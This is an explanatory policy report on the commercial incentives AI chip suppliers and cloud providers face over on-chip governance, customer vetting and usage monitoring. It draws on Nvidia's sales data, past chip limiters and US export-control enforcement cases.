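# Why AI chipmakers and cloud providers support or resist chip safety features and customer vetting

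## Who sells AI computing power and what governments ask of the sellers

AI computing power is the capacity to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips called accelerators, most of which developed from graphics processors (GPUs) originally designed for video games. A few companies design these chips, others build them into servers, and cloud companies rent the servers out. The term "hardware supplier" covers chip designers, server makers, distributors and cloud providers.

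Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials and researchers have since also asked suppliers for controls inside the chips, checks on who the buyers are, and some monitoring of how the computing power is used. Suppliers have accepted some of these measures and opposed the rest. Their reasons are mostly commercial and depend a good deal on each company's place in the supply chain and what it earns there.

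### From the design to the user

Nvidia, based in California, designs its current data-centre chips and owns the software that programmers use to run them, but it has no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), makes them. A server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Super Micro then mounts dozens of the chips in a rack. The rack goes to a cloud provider, sometimes through a distributor or system integrator, and the cloud provider rents it to an end user, such as a company training a language model.

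TSMC deals with the chip designer and has little reason to learn about anyone further down the supply chain. Nvidia knows more, but it can only estimate how much revenue comes from indirect customers, who buy through its direct customers. According to its report for the quarter to July 2026, it bases these estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. One indirect customer, which Nvidia describes only as an "AI research and deployment company", contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

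Nvidia used to assign revenue to countries by where it sent the invoice. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on the company's sales model, cites its fiscal 2025 results, in which customers invoiced in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent. Nvidia gave an innocent explanation, that customers centralise their invoicing there. It now assigns revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and acknowledges that the chips may go somewhere else. A company can be very profitable with either method without knowing where its chips are.

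Diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it, happens in the middle of the supply chain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that has pressed for technical controls on chips. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. A reseller supplied them to a Malaysian front company that the smuggler had created. The smuggler put them in a data centre there to deceive inspectors, and later sent them on to China. Each earlier seller could have pointed to a plausible customer.

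Cloud providers can see more of how AI chips are used than other sellers can, because they keep the machines in buildings they control or lease and bill users every month. They can also cut users off. But they may still not know who is behind an account or what the rented machines are computing.

Most of the profit goes to companies further up the supply chain. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 73.4 percent. For roughly the same months, TSMC reported about 60 percent and Super Micro about 9 percent. Operating margins, which also deduct overheads such as salaries and research, allow a rougher comparison with cloud companies. Nvidia's operating margin that quarter was 63 percent, compared with about 35 percent for Amazon's cloud business and about 4 percent for CoreWeave, a newer company that mainly rents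 out AI chips.

### One very large seller, a few large buyers

For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion at a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue, about twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia does not publish its share of the accelerator market, and outside estimates depend on how they treat chips that are never sold. AMD, its nearest American rival, had data-centre revenue of about $4.3 billion in the quarter to September 2025, including sales of ordinary server processors. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* lists data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter ending a month later, about twelve times as much.

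Google and Amazon design their own accelerators (Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium) and mostly rent them out through their own clouds. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and Amazon said that it had deployed nearly half a million of its own for Anthropic. A company doesn't need elaborate proof of where a chip is if the chip stays in its own buildings, so a rule requiring such proof would probably cost Google and Amazon much less than it would cost Nvidia or AMD, which ship their chips to customers.

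Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative, and they matter here because an American rule on chip features would not bind Huawei. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger bases of developers and customers. That account suits Nvidia's case against export controls and leaves out Beijing's long effort to build up domestic chipmakers.

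Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few buyers too. In fiscal 2026 one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of its revenue. In the first half of fiscal 2027 three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent, a total of 44 percent. Direct customers may not be the companies that use the chips. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where several of the biggest server makers are based, accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the July quarter, and most of those servers went to other buyers.

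The final buyers can usefully be divided into hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, smaller and newer firms such as CoreWeave. Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue in a roughly similar way. Its "Hyperscale" category covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, while "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" combines neoclouds with corporate and government buyers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports $60.1 billion in hyperscale revenue for the October quarter and $47.5 billion for the other category. Hyperscale's share of the two was 56 percent, down from 69 percent a year earlier.

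The second line overstates Nvidia's independence from its biggest customers, because hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds and Nvidia counts the chips behind those rentals as sales to neoclouds. The shift still matters for customer vetting because it moves sales from four or five hyperscalers, which have compliance departments and decades of corporate history, to a much larger group of companies, many of them young. With more sellers, there are more points at which someone has to check who the end user is.

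Nvidia has a strong reason to keep these smaller customers growing. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* links the company's investments in neoclouds to the risk that some large buyers will cut back. By July 2026, Nvidia had committed $36 billion to rent capacity from certain AI clouds if they can't find other customers for it.

### What a dominant seller can and cannot do with its position

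A supplier as large as Nvidia can dictate terms to its customers. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee leases on a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, with its liability capped at $105 billion. The published form of the guaranty commits the site to using only Nvidia's hardware designs for at least twenty years. Nvidia could presumably also require the operator to report who rents the machines, or to keep location checks switched on. Buyers would complain, but *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* notes that a laboratory that has written its programs for Nvidia's software cannot easily leave, even for cheaper chips.

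Nvidia's size also makes it cautious. One percent of its revenue in the October quarter was about $1.2 billion, including roughly $870 million of gross profit, so no rival has as much to lose from a feature that puts buyers off. Nvidia also draws the most official attention. Competition regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have asked it for information, including about how it allocates scarce supply. Refusing to sell chips to buyers who reject monitoring would give them another practice to ask about. Complying with one government's rules can also cause trouble with another government. In September 2025 Chinese regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the weaker products that American rules required.

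*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* points out that the US government is itself a customer that depends on Nvidia. The Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer will run on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the administration's plan to export American AI technology also relies on the company. That could make officials slow to punish Nvidia, in which case the threat behind any request to the company would be weaker than the law suggests.

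### The three requests

**On-chip governance** means functions built into an AI chip, its firmware or its management software that verify or limit where the chip is used, who uses it and for what. The proposals respond to a perceived weakness in the export rules. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so the government restricts whole countries and classes of product. Exporters check buyers against a blacklist called the Entity List, but a smuggler can get around it by setting up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may need years to expose the company.

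Location verification is the most modest remedy CNAS describes. Servers at known places exchange short signals with the chip, and the delay in its response shows the farthest away it could be. Officials could then confirm that the chip is not in China without learning its exact address or what it is running. The same paper describes two measures that go further. Bandwidth limits would restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would keep a buyer from building a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Offline licensing would give the chip a cryptographic permit for a set amount of computing, and the chip would slow down or stop once it used up that amount.

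In January 2024, CNAS published a longer study, *Secure, Governable Chips*, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined offline licensing and fixed limits on networking in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Later that year, James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their design puts a secure processor next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check the accelerator's work against rules that the parties can update. It could enforce far more than a location rule, but someone would have to design and test new hardware for it.

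**Customer vetting**, or know-your-customer (KYC), means finding out who a buyer or renter is, who owns it and how it will use the product. Banks have done this for decades. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies do it for customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.

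**Usage monitoring** means observing what computing a customer runs. It ranges from coarse measures, such as power draw or the number of chips in use, to the content of the work itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggests that providers use the technical data they already collect to recognise when a customer is training a very large model, without reading the customer's code or data. Chips could also do part of the reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes hardware that would attest to how much computation a training run used while keeping the model private. Such monitoring is not clearly separate from on-chip governance, and suppliers mostly care about who sees the results.

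### The supplier's calculation

A company that cares only about profit should adopt one of these measures when

M + P + F + V > E + S + T

where M is the market access it keeps, P the penalties it avoids, F the stricter rules it forestalls and V the value to paying customers. Against these stand E, the engineering cost, S, the sales lost, and T, the trust lost. All seven are expected values, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine counts as $100 million.

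Market access (M) is the incentive that researchers most want governments to offer. CNAS recommends exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had asked the public for proposals of that kind. O'Gara and colleagues also say that a company whose chips' location can be verified might keep selling to third countries that Washington would otherwise put off limits. They add that the government might have to be extremely confident before it relaxed existing controls. Suppliers therefore have reason to give much less weight to the prospect of market access until a regulation grants it.

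The penalty term (P) can give suppliers reasons both for and against monitoring customers more closely. Nvidia warns investors that it could face penalties for export violations that happened without its knowledge, which is a reason to check customers more carefully. But many export offences depend on what the seller knew or had reason to know, and a supplier with better monitoring tools will learn more, some of which may be evidence against it.

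Whether a mechanism adds to customer value (V) or reduces trust (T) depends largely on who controls it. CNAS contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave with the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip. The Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's phones and laptops, helps deter theft by letting only legitimate system software run, and buyers are content to have it. The Clipper chip contained a back door that let officials read private data. Nvidia argues that a mandate would make its chips more like the Clipper chip. It says that requirements for tracking or throttling "could introduce system vulnerabilities" and reduce demand, and that bills which never became law have already done harm because they led China's government to publicly question the safety of Nvidia's H20 chip. These statements are risk warnings, which lawyers write to protect a company from its shareholders, so they cover possible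 harms thoroughly and mention few benefits. But the Chinese reaction did happen, before any American law imposed such requirements.

Engineering cost (E) depends on how strong the mechanism has to be. O'Gara and colleagues note that some functions may need only firmware or driver changes that use security features already on the chip. But CNAS concedes that commercial chips are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a smuggler's customer may be such an attacker. A mechanism that could stop a state would therefore be a different and more expensive product.

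Lost sales (S) depend on how scarce chips are. During a shortage, a supplier that turns away a doubtful buyer sells the same chip to the next customer and loses almost nothing. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026, so turning away doubtful buyers should cost it little while they last. By November, however, its commitments to buy supply had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. If the shortage ends, Nvidia will need many buyers for that supply, and turning some away could cost it sales.

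All the numbers in this example are invented. An imaginary chip designer considering location checks earns $3 billion a year in profit from buyers who would rather not have them. If it adds the checks, it loses 5 percent of that business if every competitor has to include them too, and 30 percent if competitors are exempt.

| Invented figures | All suppliers must comply | Rivals need not comply |
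|---|---|---|
| Market access kept (M) | 400 | 400 |
| Penalties avoided (P) | 100 | 100 |
| Stricter rules forestalled (F) | 150 | 50 |
| Value to paying customers (V) | 50 | 50 |
| **Total gain** | **700** | **600** |
| Engineering cost (E) | 150 | 150 |
| Sales lost (S) | 150 | 900 |
| Trust lost (T) | 100 | 100 |
| **Total cost** | **400** | **1,150** |
| **Result** | **+300: adopt** | **−550: refuse** |

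The chip and the checks are the same in both columns. Most of the difference comes from customers who can now buy elsewhere. The F line also shrinks, because smugglers can buy from the exempt rivals, so the leaks continue and legislators pass the stricter law anyway. With rivals exempt, the designer breaks even if about 12 percent of the wary buyers' business leaves. A supplier and its critics could agree on every other line and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much of that business would leave.

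Profit margins also affect which measures sellers resist. Losing a $100 million order costs a company with Nvidia's gross margin about $75 million in gross profit and a server maker with a 9 percent margin about $9 million, so the server maker should mind losing a customer less. But a compliance programme that costs 1 percent of revenue takes about 11 percent of the server maker's gross profit and only a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's. So one would expect chip designers to object mainly to measures that deter buyers, and server makers and distributors to object mainly to measures that require staff.

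### Costs that fall on other people

The table leaves out the damage that a diverted chip might do. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that diverted chips cause 2,000 of harm a year to the public and that universal location checks would halve it. The public would gain 1,000, and the designer would receive none of it. If the trust cost in the left-hand column rose from 100 to 500, the designer's total cost would reach 800 and exceed its benefits by 100. Refusing the checks would then be the rational choice for the designer, but the public would forgo its gain of 1,000.

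Suppliers have a free-rider problem. If one company's good conduct persuades Congress to drop a bill, every company escapes the bill, including those that did nothing, so each would like another to go first and pay for the engineering. Likewise, one careless distributor may prompt new rules for the whole industry.

The first company to add a safety feature also faces a first-mover disadvantage. It pays to develop the feature, loses wary buyers to competitors and is the first to draw suspicion from foreign governments. It may also unintentionally help legislators, because a company can hardly argue that requiring a feature is impractical once the feature works in a shipping product.

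A company may refuse to adopt a measure on its own but accept it as law, because a rule that also binds its competitors removes much of the competitive disadvantage. An American law would bind Nvidia and AMD equally. It would affect Google and Amazon less, since their chips mostly stay in their own data centers, and it would not constrain Huawei. Nvidia maintains that export controls have already led some customers outside China to "design-out" American chips, and buyers who dislike location checks could do the same. But Nvidia's software is hard to leave, which has kept customers from switching to AMD for years. If switching is as hard as Nvidia's margins suggest, the share of buyers who would leave over a location check is probably closer to 5 percent than to 30, at least until Huawei can offer enough chips abroad.

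## Limits that chipmakers built for their own profit

Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But both Nvidia and Intel have restricted what customers can do with their products when they expected the restrictions to earn them more. These commercial limits are the closest precedent for on-chip governance, because the companies chose them freely and paid for them.

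### A gaming card that mined at half speed

In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners' computers compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by guessing, and the winner receives new coins. Graphics processors are well suited to mining because they can guess very quickly. Miners call the number of guesses per second the hash rate.

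That February Nvidia announced, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slowed the card down. Nvidia also launched a separate product for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). It had no display outputs, so it was of little use to gamers.

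Anyone can replace a driver, so a limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove. Nvidia instead relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (the built-in software that starts the card), according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. In May 2021 the company extended the limiter to three more models. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* explains that the new firmware required a recent driver, so owners could not go back to an older one without the limit. The change applied only to newly made cards. In Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia promised that retailers' listings and the boxes would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label, because the same models had first been sold without the limit.

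The limiter had gaps from the start. It covered only Ethereum, and a day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that a tester had mined other coins at full speed. In March, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia mistakenly released a development driver without the complete limiter. The revised version worked better and kept some of its effect for about a year. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining-software company, had reached 70 percent of full speed by August 2021 and 100 percent on most of the cards by May 2022.

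### What Nvidia gained from it

Nvidia had been through an earlier mining boom in 2017, when the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from under $10 to nearly $800. Sales staff in China reported that miners were buying gaming cards, but the company could not track which ones. Senior managers wanted to sell to miners and still protect the supply for gamers, and they launched a first line of mining processors that year, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Then cryptocurrency prices crashed and miners stopped buying, which left Nvidia with too much stock, Verdict reports.

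In May 2022, more than a year after Nvidia announced the limiter, the SEC fined the company $5.5 million for failing to tell investors in two 2017 quarterly reports how much mining had contributed to the growth in its gaming revenue. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Gamers, Nvidia's core customers, were angry about shortages and prices. 80 Level's *CMPs and Reduced Hash Rates to Avoid Price Growth for GeForce RTX* quotes an interview in which chief executive Jensen Huang said the aim was "to save GPUs for the gamers". Cards were so scarce that Nvidia could sell gamers any card that miners no longer wanted. In the supplier's calculation, lost sales (S) were close to zero and some paying customers wanted the limit (V).

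The limiter also looks like a tool for **price discrimination**, which means charging groups of customers different prices for much the same product. This works only if the group that would pay more can't buy the cheaper version. Figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* show why Nvidia needed such a barrier. An unrestricted RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million guesses a second on 224 watts, or 0.44 million per watt. The fastest mining card made 86 million on 320 watts, or 0.27 million per watt, so at the same price a miner would have chosen the gaming card. If the limiter halved the gaming card's speed without changing its power use, the card would make only 0.22 million guesses a second per watt, fewer than the mining card.

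Still, miners don't seem to have paid much of a premium. AnandTech estimated that the fastest mining card would make financial sense only at around $600. Protecting gamers and avoiding another glut were probably the stronger motives.

The mining line sold well at first. PC Gamer's *Nvidia cryptocurrency mining GPU sales soar towards $555 million in six months* reports sales of $155 million in the first quarter and a company forecast of $400 million for the second. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reports $550 million for the whole year, including $105 million in the third quarter and $24 million in the fourth. That leaves about $266 million for the second quarter, far below the forecast. Gaming revenue for the year was $12.5 billion.

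By then nearly all of Nvidia's current desktop gaming cards shipped with the limiter, but the company told investors that it still had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. The limiter put off some buyers but didn't identify the ones who remained. When NiceHash broke the limiter, Nvidia had less reason to care. Graphics card prices had been falling since about the start of 2022, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) notes.

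### Keeping gaming cards out of data centres

Nvidia's clearest case of price discrimination is older and directly concerns AI. The company sold Tesla cards for data centres that were similar to its gaming cards but more expensive. To keep the two markets apart, it had artificially slowed the gaming cards at double-precision arithmetic, a more exact kind of calculation that much scientific work needs and games do not. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that this barrier stopped working because newer kinds of work did not depend on double precision, so customers began filling data centres with gaming cards. Export rules that set a threshold by one measure of performance could fail in the same way.

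Around New Year 2018, Nvidia replaced the barrier with a clause in the licence for its gaming drivers, headed "No Datacenter Deployment". The Register (2018) found no such clause in a copy of the licence from 31 December 2017, and pointed out that the change ruled out racks of gaming cards for machine learning. Nvidia exempted blockchain processing, including cryptocurrency mining. The company said it had not built gaming cards for data centres, but Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy Nvidia's Tesla data-centre cards. Both explanations can be true, but only the second accounts for the exemption, because mining is also hard on gaming cards.

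In that version of the licence, Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the driver, so a buyer can own the card and still need Nvidia's permission to run it. In a version dated November 2023, Nvidia drops the blockchain exemption and forbids users to bypass any "technical limitation" in the software. The licence ends automatically if a user breaks its terms. Users must also supply "reasonably requested information to verify your compliance". This gives Nvidia a contractual right to ask customers what they are doing with its products, which is roughly what advocates of customer vetting want it to do for other reasons.

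It is less clear whether Nvidia uses this right. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the founder of a cloud start-up named firms that openly rented out gaming cards for machine learning, and said that one belonged to Nvidia's programme for start-ups. The reply confirmed that such use broke the licence. One forum thread is weak evidence, but it suggests that Nvidia tolerated some small offenders. The clause may still have served its purpose if large cloud providers kept buying the expensive cards because of it, since they have lawyers and a relationship with Nvidia to protect.

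### Intel's paid activation

Intel tried something closer to the offline licences that CNAS describes. It left some built-in features of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors switched off and charged customers to turn them on. Most of these features speed up particular jobs, such as moving or analysing data. Under the scheme, which Intel called On Demand, customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay according to use.

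Buyers objected that Intel seemed to be charging them twice, since the circuits were already inside processors they had bought. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the scheme. Intel has evidently abandoned it, apparently without an announcement. About fifteen years earlier, Intel had sold activation codes that unlocked extra memory and processing features on a cheap desktop processor. According to TechRadar, it soon dropped that scheme too after a hostile reception.

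The complaints were about money rather than faulty locks, so Intel's experience is better evidence about customers than about engineering. Gamers benefited from Nvidia's mining limiter, or at least hoped to, but Xeon buyers got nothing from having a feature switched off. Chip buyers would probably see a governance lock as more like Intel's, unless accepting it let them buy a chip they would otherwise be barred from buying.

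### Whether such limits would hold against a state

An essay by Rohlf (2024) compares on-chip governance to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying of films and games, and cites Intel as a precedent for switching hardware functions on and off remotely. Rohlf thinks the necessary parts largely exist. Nvidia already offers confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while the chip processes it, and designers could in theory build on that. On-chip limits would be harder to protect than Apple's Secure Enclave, which has largely held up, because a government trying to escape an export control would spend far more on breaking them than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones.

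Rohlf judges a mechanism by how the cost of attacking it grows with the number of chips. In an invented example, an attacker spends $20 million finding a software flaw that every chip shares. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $200 each, a trivial addition to the price. If the attacker instead has to extract a unique key from each chip with laboratory equipment, at $5,000 per chip, unlocking all 100,000 costs $500 million. A governance mechanism needs to force attackers to break each chip separately.

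NiceHash could distribute its workaround for Nvidia's mining limiter as ordinary software, so each additional miner could use it at almost no cost. The rewards were also small, since Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3060 could earn up to $7 a day mining coins other than Ethereum. A state-backed AI developer cut off from the best chips has a much stronger incentive to get around a limit.

The limiter isn't a fair test of stronger designs. Nvidia built it for consumer cards and needed it only while cards were scarce, so it had little reason to pay for tamper-resistant hardware. It also deliberately left the RTX 3090, its most powerful gaming card in that range, unrestricted. Rohlf warns that such gaps would ruin an export control, because the adversary would use whichever capable chip lacked the mechanism. China's domestic chip industry could eventually supply such a chip.

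### When the benefit goes to outsiders

In all three cases, the company expected to profit from the limit through steadier demand, higher-priced sales to data centres or activation fees. None of these cases shows that a supplier will restrict its own product mainly to protect people who aren't its customers.

Some evidence on that point comes from *Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders* (Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh, 2022), a peer-reviewed study of why companies adopt secure hardware. This hardware consists of chips, or parts of chips, that encrypt data, isolate sensitive code or check a machine's software when it starts. On-chip governance would use many of the same components. Between April and July 2021, the researchers held 23 interviews with 25 people, mostly in Britain, recruited with help from two trade associations. Eleven worked in design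 and manufacturing, and the others in systems integration, certification or organisations that use the equipment. One researcher sorted the transcripts by theme.

Every participant raised regulation, standards or compliance as a reason to adopt, and some thought it was the only significant one. A participant from a design company said you could "almost trace the sales" of one kind of security module from the dates when new rules arrived. Others also mentioned reputation, revenue and the protection of designs. But one participant concluded that buyers ultimately care more about price than security, because the gadgets that sell best on Amazon are cheap and insecure.

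The main barriers were cost, complexity and a shortage of people with the right skills. Participants also struggled to show that the hardware was worth buying, because it is hard to put a price on a breach that didn't happen. One participant noted that a modern car has around 100 electronic control units, so an extra 10 cents on each adds about $10 per car. The same participant still thought hardware was cheaper than software for carmakers once they counted the cost of safety testing.

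Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and leaned towards cars and electronics, and that many participants talked about what other companies ought to do. The hardware they studied mostly protects its owner. If companies often need a regulation before they add a component that protects their own products, they presumably need one even more for a component that restricts their customers.

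A government could also use its own spending to push for security features. One participant predicted that every manufacturer would fit a particular security chip if a public body insisted on having it in its laptops. Another had the opposite experience with a military order, which seemed big to the buyer but was "actually a tiny order" compared with orders for mobile phones. AI chips look more like the second case. The Energy Department's supercomputer is a large order, but the hyperscalers buy far more, so their preferences will probably matter more to chipmakers.

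## What breaking export controls has cost suppliers

A supplier's incentive to comply with a regulation depends on what the supplier would lose by breaking it, which is the penalty term (P) in the supplier's calculation. The record of US export controls now provides enough evidence for a rough estimate of P.

### How the law assigns blame

Some breaches carry **strict liability**, so a company that ships without a required licence owes a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the case of Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories. Its Shanghai subsidiary knew that equipment worth about $2.8 million was going to SMIC, a Chinese chip foundry on the Entity List, but did not realise that a transfer inside China could need an American licence. Exyte investigated and reported itself to BIS, but still had to pay $1.5 million.

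Other rules apply only if the seller has **knowledge**. Since 2020, for instance, a company has needed a licence to supply certain foreign-made products when it knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal. The legal definition of knowledge, quoted in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025), covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. Officials may infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts", which lawyers call wilful blindness.

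Violating export controls is a crime only if the violation is wilful. According to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a company with no factory or staff in the United States can commit the offence if it uses American technology.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking export controls is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to LegiList, a site that summarises bills. The fixed sum was originally $300,000, and adjustments for inflation have raised it to about $374,000. A single rack of AI servers can cost millions, so the maximum for this industry is nearly always twice the transaction value.

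### A reason not to ask

The knowledge standard gives a seller some reason not to ask where an order is going. If it learns that the order is going to China, it has to cancel the sale or commit a crime. A seller that doesn't ask keeps the sale and leaves prosecutors with a weaker case.

BIS tries to counter this with a list of **red flags**, warning signs that oblige a seller to look further before shipping, such as a customer with no business history. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the guidance requires some checking, but that the knowledge standard limits companies' liability for how their exports are used.

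Cadence, a California company that sells chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million after supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. When the sales began in 2015, the university was on the U.S. Entity List because of supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. It bought under an alias, Central South CAD Center. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* says the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Sales staff were earning commissions.

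Cadence's compliance team consisted of one person, and there is no allegation that this person knew. Carlson explains that this didn't matter, because the **collective knowledge doctrine** lets officials add together what different employees know. Technical staff had installed equipment on the university's premises. Finance staff had noticed that the customer had no internet presence or credit history. The customer's address closely matched one on the campus. Cadence asked for a letter of assurance in 2019, and the customer denied any forbidden use, but such a denial carries little weight once there are red flags.

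In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and accepted criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of over $95 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was a little over $140 million. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) values the illegal exports at more than $45 million.

All of this evidence came from ordinary business records, and Cadence had plenty of them because it dealt directly with its customer. A chip designer whose products pass through a server maker and a reseller has far fewer, and the doctrines against wilful blindness work badly on a company that was never in a position to see anything. Location verification would change that, because a check that found a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre in Shenzhen would give the designer a written red flag. A profit-seeking designer might therefore decline to build the feature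 even if it cost nothing. Officials could one day argue that refusing a cheap and reliable check is itself wilful avoidance, but neither the Cadence case nor the other settlements described here rested on that argument.

### Seagate, Applied Materials and TSMC

Ignorance does little to explain Seagate's violation. In August 2020 BIS extended its controls to certain products made abroad for Huawei with American technology. Seagate was one of only three companies that made suitable hard drives. The other two stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September that it would continue. It became Huawei's sole supplier of these drives and authorised more than $1 billion in credit so that Huawei could buy more.

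By September 2021 Seagate had supplied about 7.4 million drives worth $1.105 billion, taking the business while its two rivals obeyed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) calls the $300 million fine the largest standalone administrative penalty in the agency's history. Seagate also accepted several years of audits.

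Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid a $252 million penalty because its South Korean subsidiary sent ion implanters to SMIC without a licence. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The company had shipped them partly assembled from Massachusetts to the subsidiary, which finished them before sending them on. The company said it had misunderstood how the rules applied, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Applied Materials to pay $252 million to resolve US probes*. It still paid the statutory maximum, which was twice the value of the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) puts that value at about $126 million.

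TSMC may face a larger penalty. In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside, according to Claims Journal (2025). The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In April, The Japan Times (2025) reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more. Under the rule that caps civil penalties at twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion penalty implies at least $500 million of chips. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced a settlement or a fine since.

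The TSMC inquiry tests how the knowledge standard applies to a chip's manufacturer. TSMC may not have known who would use the chip, but it had the design, so officials could argue that it should have recognised a powerful AI processor and asked who it was for.

### The prosecution over Super Micro's servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that it is widely believed to be Super Micro.

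The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. The defendants had a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, order them as if for itself. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit that August. They reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

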